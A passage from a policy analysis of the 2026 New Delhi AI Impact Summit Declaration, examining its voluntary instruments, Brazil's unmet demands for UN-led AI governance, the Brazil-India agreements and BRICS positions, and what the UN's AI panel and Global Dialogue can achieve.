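The New Delhi Declaration is fewer than 1,000 words long, excluding its list of endorsers. It has a preamble, seven short sections and a conclusion. The seven sections correspond to the summit's pillars, which the organisers called "chakras" after the Sanskrit word for wheels. In nearly every section, the endorsing governments agree that something would be useful, such as affordable computing or better training, and then acknowledge a related voluntary project. They promise no money and set no rules for companies.

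### The seven pillars and their instruments

The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs contains ten of these voluntary projects and documents, with at least one under each pillar:

| Pillar | Instruments | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Widen access to the basic resources for AI and support local innovation |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Help countries copy successful uses of AI |
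| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note | Collect tools, tests and good practice |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Connect researchers and pool their AI capabilities |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform that had no name yet | Exchange knowledge and methods |
| Human capital | Principles on reskilling and a playbook on workforce development | Prepare workers for an economy that uses AI |
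| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure | Reduce the energy and other resources that AI needs |

The charter comes closest to Brazil's concerns because it deals with who can get the computing power, datasets and models that AI development requires. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights organisation, says in its column *AI Impact Summit* (2026) that the charter gives important guidance on neglected languages, open technical standards and skills. But it complains that the charter's first goal is to build up AI capacity, without considering workers, the environment or human rights. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, count only 25 countries and international organisations that endorsed the charter, little more than a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration. A Brazilian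 university could quote the charter when asking an Indian data centre for cheap computing time, but the data centre would not have to agree.

The Global AI Impact Commons is a collection of AI projects that have already worked somewhere. Each entry follows a standard format and lists the results, the partners, and the money, staff and technology a similar project would need. Singh and colleagues give the example of Adalat AI, a system for Indian courts that is now in pilot use in Africa. According to its entry, the system needs few resources and suits countries that share India's common-law tradition. Brazil has a civil-law system, so a Brazilian court official could learn from the entry that Adalat AI might need more adaptation there.

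That information is useful and fairly cheap to provide, as long as somebody keeps it up to date. Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India, which helped with the Commons, say it needs a permanent institution and stable funding. They also want it to include failed projects. A government deciding what to buy would need to know about those at least as much as about the successes.

The Trusted AI Commons does a similar job for testing. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes it as a repository of tools and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems). A regulator with few specialists could use one of these tests instead of designing its own. According to Singh and colleagues, the working group on this pillar had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which appears to be the same project. The declaration does not contain the word "safety".

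### What "take note of" and "voluntary" mean in practice

The endorsers merely "take note" of most of these instruments. In 2001 the UN General Assembly stated that this phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval, and diplomats generally read it the same way elsewhere. Brazil could therefore endorse the declaration while disliking the charter.

The wording is slightly warmer in two places. The endorsers "recognize" the development of the Trusted AI Commons and that the principles on efficient AI "would guide us" towards resilient and efficient systems. The second phrase is the closest the text comes to a promise, but it requires little, as India's case shows. India signed the principles, according to Singh and colleagues, and its data-centre capacity may grow from about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 gigawatts by 2030. Yet a company can build a data centre in India without a comprehensive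 environmental impact assessment, and the IT ministry's efficiency guidelines are only advisory. Nobody can enforce the principles, though campaigners can now quote them to the government, which may have some effect.

The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, applying it to companies as well as governments. Its endorsers recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" in making AI secure, whereas Lula wanted public authorities to set rules that companies would have to follow.

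### Brazil's demands against the wording

Lula's main demand was for the UN to lead on AI governance, as ANBA reported, but the declaration contains neither "United Nations" nor "multilateral". The nearest phrase is a promise to work "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives". Derechos Digitales reads this generously, as a reference to multilateral processes already under way and a validation of the UN's work. A Brazilian diplomat could make that argument in a UN meeting, but an American diplomat could just as easily reject it, because the phrase is broad enough to cover the G7 and Pax Silica too. The declaration does explicitly support multistakeholder cooperation, in both the preamble and the conclusion.

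Lula's main example of unfairness was foreign companies profiting from Brazilian data, but the declaration does not contain the words "data", "companies", "competition" or "regulation". It also omits the harms he had warned about, such as disinformation.

In CircleID, James Görgen lists further omissions, including technology transfer and the compulsory licensing of AI models. Compulsory licensing means that a government lets others use a protected technology without the owner's consent, usually for a fee. Lula's government did this with an HIV drug in 2007. An equivalent for AI might let a Brazilian company run an American developer's model on terms set by the Brazilian state. The United States would almost certainly have refused to endorse a text that called for compulsory licensing, so it is a little harsh to fault India for leaving it out. It is fairer to criticize the declaration for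 not mentioning the UN, because India had agreed to mention it in similar texts before.

The declaration mentions sovereignty once, when the endorsers promise to build a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". The word has its traditional meaning here, a state's right to run its own affairs. The phrase helps with only one of the four kinds of sovereignty that Beatriz Vasconcellos distinguished, which is governance. Brazil could quote it if another government objected to its AI bill, but it would not help a Brazilian ministry keep control of its data or keep working after a foreign supplier withdrew. The phrase also suited Kratsios, who had argued that AI governance must be local.

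Some of the wording favours Brazil. The endorsers want all countries to be able to "develop, adopt and deploy AI", and "develop" fits Brazil's plan to train its own models in Portuguese. They also support "appropriate policy frameworks" for AI, without defining them. Nothing in the declaration conflicts with the bills before the Brazilian Congress, which made it easier for Brazil to endorse a text that left out most of what Lula had asked for.

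### How the text compares with Paris and the BRICS statement

The statement from the Paris summit a year earlier had much more of what Brazil wanted. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces a draft dated 30 January 2025, and the final version kept the passages described here. The participants acknowledged "existing multilateral initiatives on AI", including UN General Assembly resolutions, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start the global dialogue on AI governance and the scientific panel that the compact had called for.

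The General Assembly had created both bodies before the New Delhi summit, so the governments there could have welcomed them in a single sentence without promising anything new.

The Paris participants also spoke of helping developing countries build AI capacity. They made avoiding market concentration a priority but attached no measure to it, so it fell far short of limiting big technology companies. Still, the Paris statement mentioned three of Brazil's main concerns (the UN, developing countries and corporate concentration), while the New Delhi Declaration mentions none of them.

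However, Brazil endorsed the Paris text even though it also supported a multistakeholder approach. This complicates Dias and Görgen's argument that the word "multistakeholder" in the New Delhi text amounts to a choice against the UN. The Paris text included both the UN and multistakeholder models, while the New Delhi text kept the multistakeholder language and dropped the references to the UN.

The BRICS leaders' statement of July 2025 is even closer to Brazil's position. The leaders wrote that AI governance should address the needs of all countries, "especially those of the Global South", and should operate under national rules and the UN Charter. Brazil, India and China endorsed all three texts in little more than a year, so they evidently did not consider a reference to the UN essential. They included one when the other governments involved agreed, and in New Delhi the United States was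 also involved.

References to AI safety, like Brazil's concerns, disappeared as the summits grew. Singh and colleagues counted 15 in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. India set the subject of the meeting, but it got its long list of endorsers partly by leaving out the questions on which governments disagreed most. The list is therefore weaker evidence of influence than Singh and colleagues suggest. They think it shows that a country from the Global South can set the terms of a major negotiation on technology, and that India succeeded in balancing different approaches to AI.

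### What the drafts show

The earliest dated step in the public record is a Council of the EU document of 15 January, *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), which concerned the preparation of "a statement or declaration" for the summit. It was on the agenda of a working party of EU officials on 22 January. By 10 February the Council was sending national delegations a "revised" text, so the EU had less than four weeks to influence the text through this channel. India may have consulted other governments earlier.

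The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a note dated 13 February, contains the version that the European Commission was to endorse on behalf of the EU. Its wording matches the 10 February draft, including the errors. In both, governments would work "in complimentarily" with other initiatives and "to fostering" a shared understanding. The published declaration has neither error, uses "centred" instead of "centered" and omits a placeholder for the number of countries.

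The note of 13 February also marks the second step in the EU's internal procedure for non-binding texts. A substantive change after that date, such as a new sentence on the UN, would probably have meant going back to the 27 member states with less than a week left. Other governments had their own procedures, which is partly why Lula's speech came too late to change the text. Journalists also had the draft before India published the declaration. MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) described it on 20 February.

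These documents do not show who wanted the UN left out, or whether anyone asked to include it. The word "revised" means that at least one earlier version existed, but none appears to be public. India may never have mentioned the UN because it expected American objections, or it may have started with something like the Paris wording and dropped it after a government complained. Brazil may have asked for a reference without success, or it may not have asked. The new name for the AI Safety Commons suggests that somebody reviewed the vocabulary carefully, but not which person or government did so.

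Brazilian diplomats presumably received the draft around the same time as the EU. If so, they knew by early February that the declaration would not mention the UN, and had at least nine days to tell Lula and object. An earlier draft, or a comment that Brazil sent to New Delhi, would best show how hard the Brazilian government tried to change the text.

### From 88 endorsers to 92

On Friday 20 February, when publication was due, Vaishnaw said there was "huge consensus" on the declaration. He had more than 70 signatories and hoped to pass 80, according to Arab News. "We are just trying to maximize the number", he said. The wording had not changed for ten days, so the one-day delay was probably meant to add signatories rather than revise the text.

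The extra day worked, and Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that 86 countries had backed the declaration when it came out. The EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) brought the total to 88. Four more countries joined later, so the Indian foreign ministry's list now has 92 names, 90 of them countries.

Some published figures are wrong because the endorsers include both countries and organisations. Singh and colleagues at one point give 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, which counts the two organisations twice. The Pioneer put 81 nations in its headline and 88 endorsers in the article.

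The UN system appears in the published document only through IFAD, a UN agency listed last among the endorsers.

### The claim that Lula was reluctant

The claim that Lula hesitated comes from one sentence near the end of Görgen's article in CircleID, published the week after the summit. Görgen wrote that "it is known that Lula was reluctant to sign" because of the missing references to multilateralism and the UN, and that Brazil "ended up endorsing the document at the last minute". He did not say who knew this or how. Dias repeated the claim in Tech Policy Press on 27 February, but the only source she gave was CircleID.

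Görgen could have heard about the decision from colleagues close to it. His byline describes him as a "Specialist in Public Policy and Government Management", a career in Brazil's federal civil service whose members work across the ministries. But the byline does not name a ministry, and the article is an opinion piece in which he praises Lula's speech and treats the declaration as a failure. Lula's reluctance to approve the text would support that argument.

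Neither Lula's office nor the foreign ministry appears to have confirmed or denied the story, and no Brazilian newspaper appears to have reported it independently. What Brazilian officials did say in public gives little sign of displeasure:

- On 20 February, the day before the declaration came out, the Brazilian ambassador, Kenneth da Nobrega, praised India's efforts in organising the summit, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).
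- On 22 February, the day after, Lula held a long press conference, which Planalto published in full. He defended multilateralism and called for a stronger UN, but he did not mention the declaration, and no journalist asked him about it.

At the same press conference, Lula said that he and Modi had discussed nothing that could cause controversy in their private meeting the day before, because "I did not come here to discuss divergence". If that is accurate, he did not raise the missing references with Modi on the day that India was collecting the final names. A president on a state visit has good reasons to be polite about his host, and praise is part of an ambassador's job. Their silence is evidence against a serious dispute between the two governments, but hardly any evidence against private irritation.

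The timing is consistent with Görgen's account but does not prove it. The number of governments and organisations on the list rose from more than 70 to 88 in roughly a day, so a dozen or more probably joined late, and Brazil could have been one of them. The list is alphabetical, so Brazil's place on it does not show when it joined. Brazil was not among the countries that joined after publication.

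Görgen's claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Lula argued for UN-led rules at the summit, so he is unlikely to have liked a text without them. The "last minute" decision is less well supported, because the only evidence for it is Görgen's word. Brazil also did not enter a formal reservation, which is a written statement that a country does not accept part of a text. India's list has no note beside Brazil's name.

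### What else Brazil could have done

Brazil could have declined to endorse the declaration. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer, so nearly 30 had not endorsed the declaration even after the late endorsements. Most of these absences attracted no attention, but Brazil's would have, because Lula was among the most prominent guests and was staying on in New Delhi for a state visit.

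Two governments had refused to endorse the Paris statement, for almost opposite reasons. The American vice-president complained that excessive regulation could hold back innovation. Britain objected that the statement "did not provide clarity on global governance" and neglected national security, as Singh and colleagues report. Britain's objection is the closer precedent for Brazil, which also thought a summit text was too weak on governance. The precedent is not encouraging, because Britain's refusal did not change the Paris statement, and a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contains even less about global governance.

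Refusing to endorse the declaration would also have separated Brazil from most of its usual partners. Every BRICS member except South Africa is on India's list, including China and Russia, although the group's leaders had called for UN leadership seven months earlier. A refusal would have exposed that inconsistency and embarrassed India just as the two governments were signing agreements on minerals and digital technology. Those agreements were worth more to Brazil than a protest against a non-binding declaration.

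Brazil's third option was to endorse the declaration and publish a short statement alongside it. Governments regularly do this at the UN, where they call it an explanation of position. Argentina did it at the G20 summit Brazil hosted in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, when it joined the leaders' declaration but publicly distanced itself from parts of it. In New Delhi, Brazil could have written that it understood "existing international initiatives" to include the UN's dialogue and scientific panel, and that it regretted that the declaration did not refer to developing countries.

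Such a statement would have lost Brazil some goodwill in New Delhi, though much less than a refusal. It might also have attracted other governments that had supported the UN wording in Paris, and it would have recorded an interpretation of the phrase about international initiatives that Brazil could cite later. Brazil does not appear to have published one. If another government cites the declaration as proof that Brazil accepts the multistakeholder model, Brazilian diplomats can respond with Lula's speech but not with a statement about the declaration itself.

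## The agreements between Brazil and India and the prospects of a joint bloc

On 21 February, hours before India published the summit declaration, Lula and Modi met at Hyderabad House in New Delhi and their governments concluded ten documents. The documents covered subjects including critical minerals, digital cooperation, health, small businesses and traditional knowledge, according to News On AIR (2026). Lula brought more than 11 cabinet ministers and over 300 business people. Brazil's ambassador, Kenneth da Nobrega, called it the largest delegation ever, Asianet Newsable reported.

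Brazil gained more from its agreements with India than from the summit declaration. But Lula had also said in New Delhi that developing countries should negotiate as a bloc, and two governments can cooperate extensively without negotiating jointly.

### What Lula and Modi signed

Critical minerals are raw materials, such as lithium and rare earths, that industry needs and few countries supply. India's foreign ministry expected the minerals agreement to encourage exploration, research and technology transfer, and to let India learn from Brazil's experience in processing and recycling, according to Arab News' *India signs critical minerals pact with Brazil as leaders meet in New Delhi* (2026). These expected benefits do not include a commitment by Brazil to sell India a set quantity of minerals or by India to pay for a mine.

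The Brazil-India Digital Partnership for the Future covers digital public infrastructure and AI. According to Dias, the two governments agreed to talk more about their national strategies and about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their languages differ, so they would probably share methods more than models. For instance, India has spent years recording speech in languages with little written material, and Brazil could use the same techniques for its indigenous languages. The partnership does not appear to have a budget or a deadline for producing anything.

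Only the trade target has both a sum and a deadline, and both have shifted. In February the leaders promised to raise trade above $20 billion within five years, a goal they had already set in Brasília in July 2025. On 31 August an official statement gave the goal as $30 billion by 2030, according to IANS's *India, Brazil aim to expand bilateral trade to $30 billion by 2030* (2026). A few days earlier, Correio do Povo's *Brasil amplia comércio com Índia e retoma diálogo sobre tarifaço* still gave the figure as $20 billion. Rodríguez Delis (2026), in *India y Brasil reafirman sólida asociación estratégica*, reported the $30 billion goal again on 31 October.

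By Indian figures, trade was about $12 billion in the year to March 2025, so it would have to grow to roughly two and a half times that to reach $30 billion. The target binds nobody, since companies do the trading. Brazil also cannot cut tariffs on Indian goods on its own, because it sets them jointly with its partners in the South American customs union Mercosur. The priorities in the August statement were medicines, chemicals, engineering goods and machinery, so the countries could meet the target without trading anything related to AI.

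Officials kept meeting after February:

- In July, at a BRICS meeting in Hyderabad, the labour ministries agreed to cooperate on digital labour platforms (such as ride-hailing and delivery apps), skills and social protection, according to Webindia123's *India, Brazil agree to cooperate on digital labour platforms, skills, social protection* (2026).
- In August the two governments signed a memorandum on telecommunications and information technology, also beside a BRICS meeting, as IANS's *India, Brazil sign ICT MoU to deepen digital, telecom cooperation* (2026) reported.
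- In September they held a working meeting on trade, investment, technology, energy and health during the BRICS gathering in New Delhi, according to Correio do Brasil's *Brasil e Índia estreitam laços comerciais durante o encontro do BRICS* (2026).

This is a respectable pace for two governments on opposite sides of the world. But the meetings have so far produced only further agreements to cooperate, and no mine, shared dataset or jointly built AI model. All three also took place around BRICS events in India, so the pace may drop in 2027, when China takes over the chair.

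### Why each country needs the other

Lula described the meeting as one between "a digital superpower and a renewable energy superpower" (Brazilian government, 2026). The description reflects a real exchange, though it flatters both countries.

Dias writes that Brazil has the world's second-largest reserves. That ranking applies to rare earths, and China is first. These metals go into the strong magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and computer hard drives. India has large deposits, but they contain little of the heavier rare earths, such as dysprosium, that keep a magnet working at high temperatures. Brazil has clay deposits that contain these heavier rare earths.

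Companies still have to mine the reserves, separate the ore into individual elements, turn those into metal and make the magnets. China dominates every step after mining. Brazilian ore would do little to reduce India's dependence on China if a Chinese plant separated it.

Somebody has to build those plants elsewhere, and the two governments could end up competing for them. Lula has said Brazil will not export raw minerals and buy back finished goods. India wants the factories too, and in November 2025 its cabinet approved ₹72.8 billion to start making rare-earth magnets at home. In a workable compromise, Brazil would separate the elements and India would make the magnets. The February agreement allows for this but, judging by its published descriptions, does not specify which country will do what.

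The minerals agreement also fits American policy better than Lula's talk of an independent Global South suggests. India had joined Pax Silica the day before, and one of that group's main aims is to buy fewer minerals from China.

The case for partnership in digital technology rests on the two countries' similarities. Rafael Zanatta, director of Data Privacy Brasil, told Dias that Brazil was looking for partners with "large populations that produce data and culture", and with money to invest in science and technology. Both countries also have public payment systems that most adults use. India's UPI began in 2016 and Brazil's Pix in 2020. *Do Pix à transição energética* (Morais, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presents UPI as the inspiration for Pix.

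Brazil's Pix and India's UPI are alike for the person paying, but the state is more involved in Brazil's system. Brazil's central bank requires the larger banks to offer Pix, and it suspended WhatsApp's new payment service in June 2020, a few months before Pix began. India let foreign-owned apps carry most UPI payments. Officials in both countries are proud of their systems but would draw rather different lessons from them about how to treat a foreign AI company.

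### How each would treat a foreign AI company

Zanatta attributes the difference to Modi's push, in the year before the summit, to speed up an industrial policy covering minerals, chips, data centres and training. Zanatta considers this policy "very much aligned" with what the United States wants. Brazil also wants the investment, but its AI bill starts from the rights of the people affected by AI.

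Suppose an American company sells a model that screens job applications, and a retail chain uses it in Brazil and India. The model rejects a woman in Recife and a man in Pune, and neither knows why.

Under the bill as Brazil's Senate passed it, hiring is a high-risk use of AI. The woman could ask for an explanation, challenge the decision and have a person review it. The American developer and the retailer would each have duties, including testing for discrimination and keeping records. A regulator could fine a company up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais (around $9 million) per violation. The bill is not yet law, but Brazil's 2018 data protection law already lets her ask for a review of any decision that a machine made alone.

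The man in Pune has much less legal recourse. India's data protection law provides for a right to see and correct the personal data a company holds, but not a right to have a decision explained. The government's AI guidelines add only voluntary measures. Before the summit, India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, recommended home-grown tools and "self-assessment protocols", according to Outlook Business' *Global South Looks Upto India and its Role in Global AI Landscape* (2025). Under that approach, the American developer would check its own model for bias and decide what to do about the result.

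An Indian official could defend this with India's usual argument that strict rules burden small developers most. A Brazilian official could answer that a bad model harms the applicants it rejects either way. Both are right, and the choice depends partly on how many people already have jobs and services that a faulty system could take from them.

Since 20 February 2026, the day before its agreements with Brazil, India has required online platforms to label AI-generated content and to take down some unlawful material within three hours of an order. These rules are stricter than many of Brazil's. India tends to regulate firmly when content might cause public disorder or deceive people on a large scale, and lightly when AI systems make decisions about individuals. The AI law that India's government is now planning could narrow this difference.

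### What BRICS said on AI under India

India chaired BRICS in 2026 and could continue the work on AI governance that Brazil had started a year earlier. In their statement from Rio de Janeiro, BRICS leaders had asked for AI governance "grounded in personal data protection" and for UN leadership. India kept to that position at first. In September 2025, as the incoming chair, it presided over a meeting in New York where BRICS foreign ministers called for AI governance under the UN, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025).

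At their next meeting, in New Delhi in May 2026, the foreign ministers discussed AI mainly as a source of growth. They wanted international cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). Access had also been India's theme at the AI summit three months earlier. The meeting produced a chair's statement, which diplomats generally use when members cannot agree on a full joint text, so its wording carries less weight than the leaders' statement from Rio.

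BRICS leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September and unanimously adopted a declaration, according to IANS's *BRICS nations reaffirm commitment to reforming and improving global governance* (2026). It shares the name New Delhi Declaration with the AI summit's text but has no connection with it. The leaders upheld "the central role of the UN in the international system", according to the text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). That sentence is about peace, development and human rights in general and does not mention AI, but Brazil can quote it in support of UN-led AI rules.

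The leaders recognised "immense opportunities" in AI for growth and sustainable development, according to Xinhua's report *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (People's Daily Online, 2026). Xinhua's choice of that sentence suggests that AI rules were not the main news of India's year in the chair, whereas in Rio the leaders had issued a separate statement on AI. But the report is a short news item, so the choice does not prove that the leaders abandoned their earlier position.

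The same report contains a better sign of independence, a passage in which the leaders deplored attempts to undermine multilateral institutions, including by deliberately withholding dues. They did not name the United States, but it was the obvious target. India supported this language seven months after joining Pax Silica, so fear of offending Washington cannot be the whole reason for its caution on AI.

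The BRICS science academies went further than the ministers. In INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), they complained that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms". At a meeting on a draft of their declaration, they were close to agreement on shared computing infrastructure, joint data platforms and multilingual models, according to New Kerala (2026). Their position combines a diagnosis close to Lula's with India's remedy. But the academies can only advise, and a shared computing centre would need money from the governments.

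### Jaishankar's meetings in New York

On 22 September, Jaishankar chaired a meeting of "Like-Minded Global South Countries and Friends" at the UN in New York. He said the Global South was in the "back row of decision-making" and should depend less on the North for technology. On AI, he proposed that members share tools and frameworks they had developed themselves, according to Prokerala's *EAM Jaishankar calls for strengthening Global South solidarity to face crises* (2026).

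Lula could have given most of that speech. But the AI proposal was modest, and the report of the meeting mentions no decision by the other governments to act on it. The proposal was not new either, as Jaishankar had listed AI among the areas for cooperation at the same meeting a year earlier, according to Telangana Today's *Jaishankar outlines multi-pronged Global South strategy at UN meet* (2025). Discussing AI every September can keep it on the agenda, but a bloc would need a position that its members had agreed to defend in other forums.

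Two days later Jaishankar met the foreign ministers of Brazil and South Africa, Mauro Vieira and Ronald Lamola. The three countries have had their own forum, IBSA, since 2003. The ministers jointly condemned a terrorist attack in Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, according to Prokerala's *Global South's voice will continue to matter amidst geopolitical fragmentation, conflicts* (2026).

IBSA has also produced the nearest thing to a joint technology project. In November 2025 Modi proposed an IBSA "digital innovation alliance", through which the three countries would share systems such as India's UPI payment platform. The proposal would not have committed them to a common position on regulating AI companies.

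Jaishankar came closest to stating India's view of global rules in his speech to the General Assembly on 26 September. He said every nation has the right to shape its own AI ecosystem, with its own models and strategies for using them, according to Webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026). Brazil would agree, but a government could use the same principle to resist UN rules it disliked. Kratsios had said something very similar in New Delhi when he rejected global governance.

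### The beginning of a bloc, or a substitute for one

On a hopeful reading, coalitions grow out of routine cooperation. Officials who have worked together on payments or minerals know whom to call when they need support for a UN text, and each government has more to lose by letting the other down. Da Nobrega took this view in February when he told ANI that the visit was taking relations "to a new level".

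There is some precedent for a joint bloc. In 2003 Brazil and India led about twenty developing countries against an American and European proposal on farm trade at the World Trade Organization. They cooperated even though Brazil wanted to open foreign markets to its crops and India wanted to protect its own farmers. The proposal failed, and both countries became central to the talks. But their disagreement remained, and in July 2008 Brazil accepted a compromise that India rejected.

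Brazil and India's record on internet governance is less encouraging. In October 2011, after a seminar with Brazil and South Africa, India proposed a UN committee of 50 governments to oversee internet policy. Brazil did not join the formal proposal, and in 2015 India itself backed the multistakeholder model. On AI, Brazil is now keener than India on a UN body, the reverse of their positions in 2011.

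A sceptic could argue that each bilateral agreement makes a bloc less necessary. If Brazil can get Indian help with digital systems and India can get access to Brazilian minerals, neither needs a common position that would annoy the United States. Smaller countries such as Ghana and Uganda would gain nothing from a memorandum between Brazil and India, although they need Lula's union most.

American tariffs were a fair test of whether Brazil and India would bargain together, because both had faced rates of 50% on many goods in 2025. India announced its own deal for a lower rate less than three weeks before Lula's visit. When the US Supreme Court then ruled on the tariffs, the two governments chose to "wait and watch", according to The Wire's *India Brazil sign critical minerals pact* (2026). If they did not bargain together over tariffs, which directly cost both countries money, they are unlikely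 to do so soon over AI, where they want different things.

The evidence so far favours the sceptical reading for AI rules. Brazil and India have been strategic partners since 2006, long enough for a bloc to have moved past its early stages if one were forming. The hopeful reading is more plausible for technology, where the two countries could still build something that others can use.

A joint position on AI companies would have to start with a subject on which Brazil and India already want something similar, and payment for training data is the best candidate. But Brazil's AI bill would let authors refuse the use of their work, while the Indian government's working paper would let companies pay a fee to use anything they could lawfully access. Still, developers would find a shared demand for payment from two countries with more than 1.6 billion people combined much harder to ignore than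 separate demands.

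## Whether the United Nations can do what Brazil asks of it

Brazil would not need India's agreement to raise the issue of payment for training data at the UN. Any member state can propose a resolution in the General Assembly, which can pass it by a vote. But the Assembly cannot order an American company to pay, and its two new AI bodies have even less power. Lula wants the UN to lead on AI rules, so much of his agenda depends on what it can achieve while its strongest members are free to disregard it.

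### Görgen's argument for keeping states in charge

In CircleID, James Görgen makes the fullest Brazilian case against multistakeholder governance. He argues that states at the UN negotiate as formal equals and can write binding rules. A multistakeholder forum adds companies and other groups, has no clear hierarchy of responsibilities and decides by consensus. In his view, a participant's influence then depends more on its money and technology than on whom it represents.

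If Ghana proposed that AI developers pay for the Twi recordings they use to train their models, it could win a vote in the General Assembly despite American opposition. In a forum that also required the companies' consent, one large developer could block the proposal. That developer could also send ten specialists to every meeting, while Ghana might be able to afford one.

Because large AI models cost so much to build, Görgen expects the real bargaining to be between the largest companies and the major states, with developing countries reduced to customers and suppliers of data.

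This explains why Ghana might prefer the UN, but it exaggerates what Ghana could win there. A resolution on payment would only be a recommendation, and a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. The United States could ignore the resolution and stay out of the treaty. Wealth and technology therefore matter a lot in both kinds of forum, although the UN at least lets Ghana put on record that a majority of countries support its position.

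### What happened at ICANN

Görgen's main historical evidence is ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. The American government supervised it under a contract until 2016, then handed oversight to ICANN's community of companies, experts, users and governments. According to Görgen, American technology companies then took control, and civil society became "a decorative layer".

Brazil has already lost a dispute with a company at ICANN. In 2012 the company Amazon applied to run the internet ending ".amazon", and Brazil and Peru objected because it is the name of a region they share. ICANN's committee of governments backed them, and the board rejected the application in 2014. Amazon appealed to an independent panel, which ruled in 2017 that the board had deferred to the governments without checking whether they had good public-policy reasons. The board let the application proceed in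 2019, although Brazil and Peru still objected.

Görgen also complains about prices, with good reason. Applying for a new top-level domain cost $185,000 in 2012, and only 17 of the 1,930 applications came from Africa.

However, ICANN manages domain names and numerical addresses, and has no authority over search engines, social networks or cloud services. American companies came to dominate those markets through investment, scale and weak competition enforcement, and a UN agency in charge of domain names would hardly have stopped them. The ICANN case supports Görgen's claim that rich participants do well in shared forums, but it does not show that shared governance caused the concentration he objects to.

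He also warns that the AI summits could repeat the "rhetorical stalemate" of the World Summit on the Information Society, which began in 2003, but that example counts against his argument because the summit was a UN process. Brazil and other developing countries hoped to use it to bring internet names under intergovernmental control, but came away in 2005 with an annual discussion forum.

### Civil society's place in New Delhi

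Defenders of the multistakeholder model say that governments leave out expertise and the people most affected by a technology. One of them, Jason Pielemeier, runs the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, campaigners, investors and academics. In Geneva in July he recommended the São Paulo principles as a guide for AI governance, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The principles came out of NetMundial, a process led by Brazil's government and its Internet Steering Committee. Only nine of the committee's 21 members represent the government. Brazil has therefore practised and promoted a version of the model that Görgen attacks.

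Apar Gupta, the founding director of India's Internet Freedom Foundation, concluded in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026) that the format of the New Delhi summit gave multinational companies parity with sovereign governments. He reviewed the programme the day before the summit opened and found that government bodies were helping to organise about 40% of the 793 public events, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. Chief executives had a roundtable and access to heads of state, but labour leaders and human rights defenders had no equivalent.

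He was describing a plan, but later accounts support what he said about access. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that civil society could not attend on the day Modi addressed heads of state and senior executives. Pielemeier co-wrote the paper, so the complaint comes from people who want the model to succeed. Alondra Nelson raised the same problem on the summit's only all-women panel, which had the last slot on the last day, in what Brookings calls "a far-off room".

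Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) goes further and describes strong civil society engagement as "woefully absent", which is too sweeping. According to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Phase One* (2026), the alliance and a Delhi university centre brought together close to 300 people for private discussions on 16 February. More than 400 people from over 55 countries attended their public meeting the next day, an official satellite event. Civil society groups could talk to each other and to some officials, but they had little say in the summit's decisions. Hickok and colleagues write that these groups were granted the terms of their inclusion rather than negotiating them.

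The host government controlled access to the hall in New Delhi, which weakens any argument Görgen could make from all this that shared governance favours companies. A forum run entirely by states could also keep critics out, and some UN members tolerate them much less than India does. The summit better supports the view that participation should not depend on the host's goodwill. Hickok and colleagues want a standard procedure for outside contributions, a coordinating body that lasts from one summit to the next, and checks on whether governments and companies keep their promises.

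### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created its two AI bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. One is the scientific panel whose members the United States later voted against. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish explain how both work in a policy brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries.

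| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | All 193 member states, alongside companies, civil society and researchers |
| What it produces | An annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Discussions and a summary by two co-chairs |
| How long it lasts | Members serve for three years | One more session, in New York in May 2027, unless the Assembly extends it |
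| Power to bind states | None | None |

Brazil complains, for example, that foreign companies profit from Brazilian data. The panel could estimate how much the data is worth and who earns the money. Governments could then discuss the estimate at the Dialogue, and the co-chairs could record that many of them wanted companies to pay. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can require payment, so the General Assembly would then have to start treaty negotiations, or Brazil's Congress would have to pass a law.

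The Dialogue is also less purely multilateral than Görgen suggests. The Assembly designed it to involve "all relevant stakeholders", and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government took part in the first session. Unlike in New Delhi, though, every state has a right to attend, even against the host's wishes.

### What the panel found

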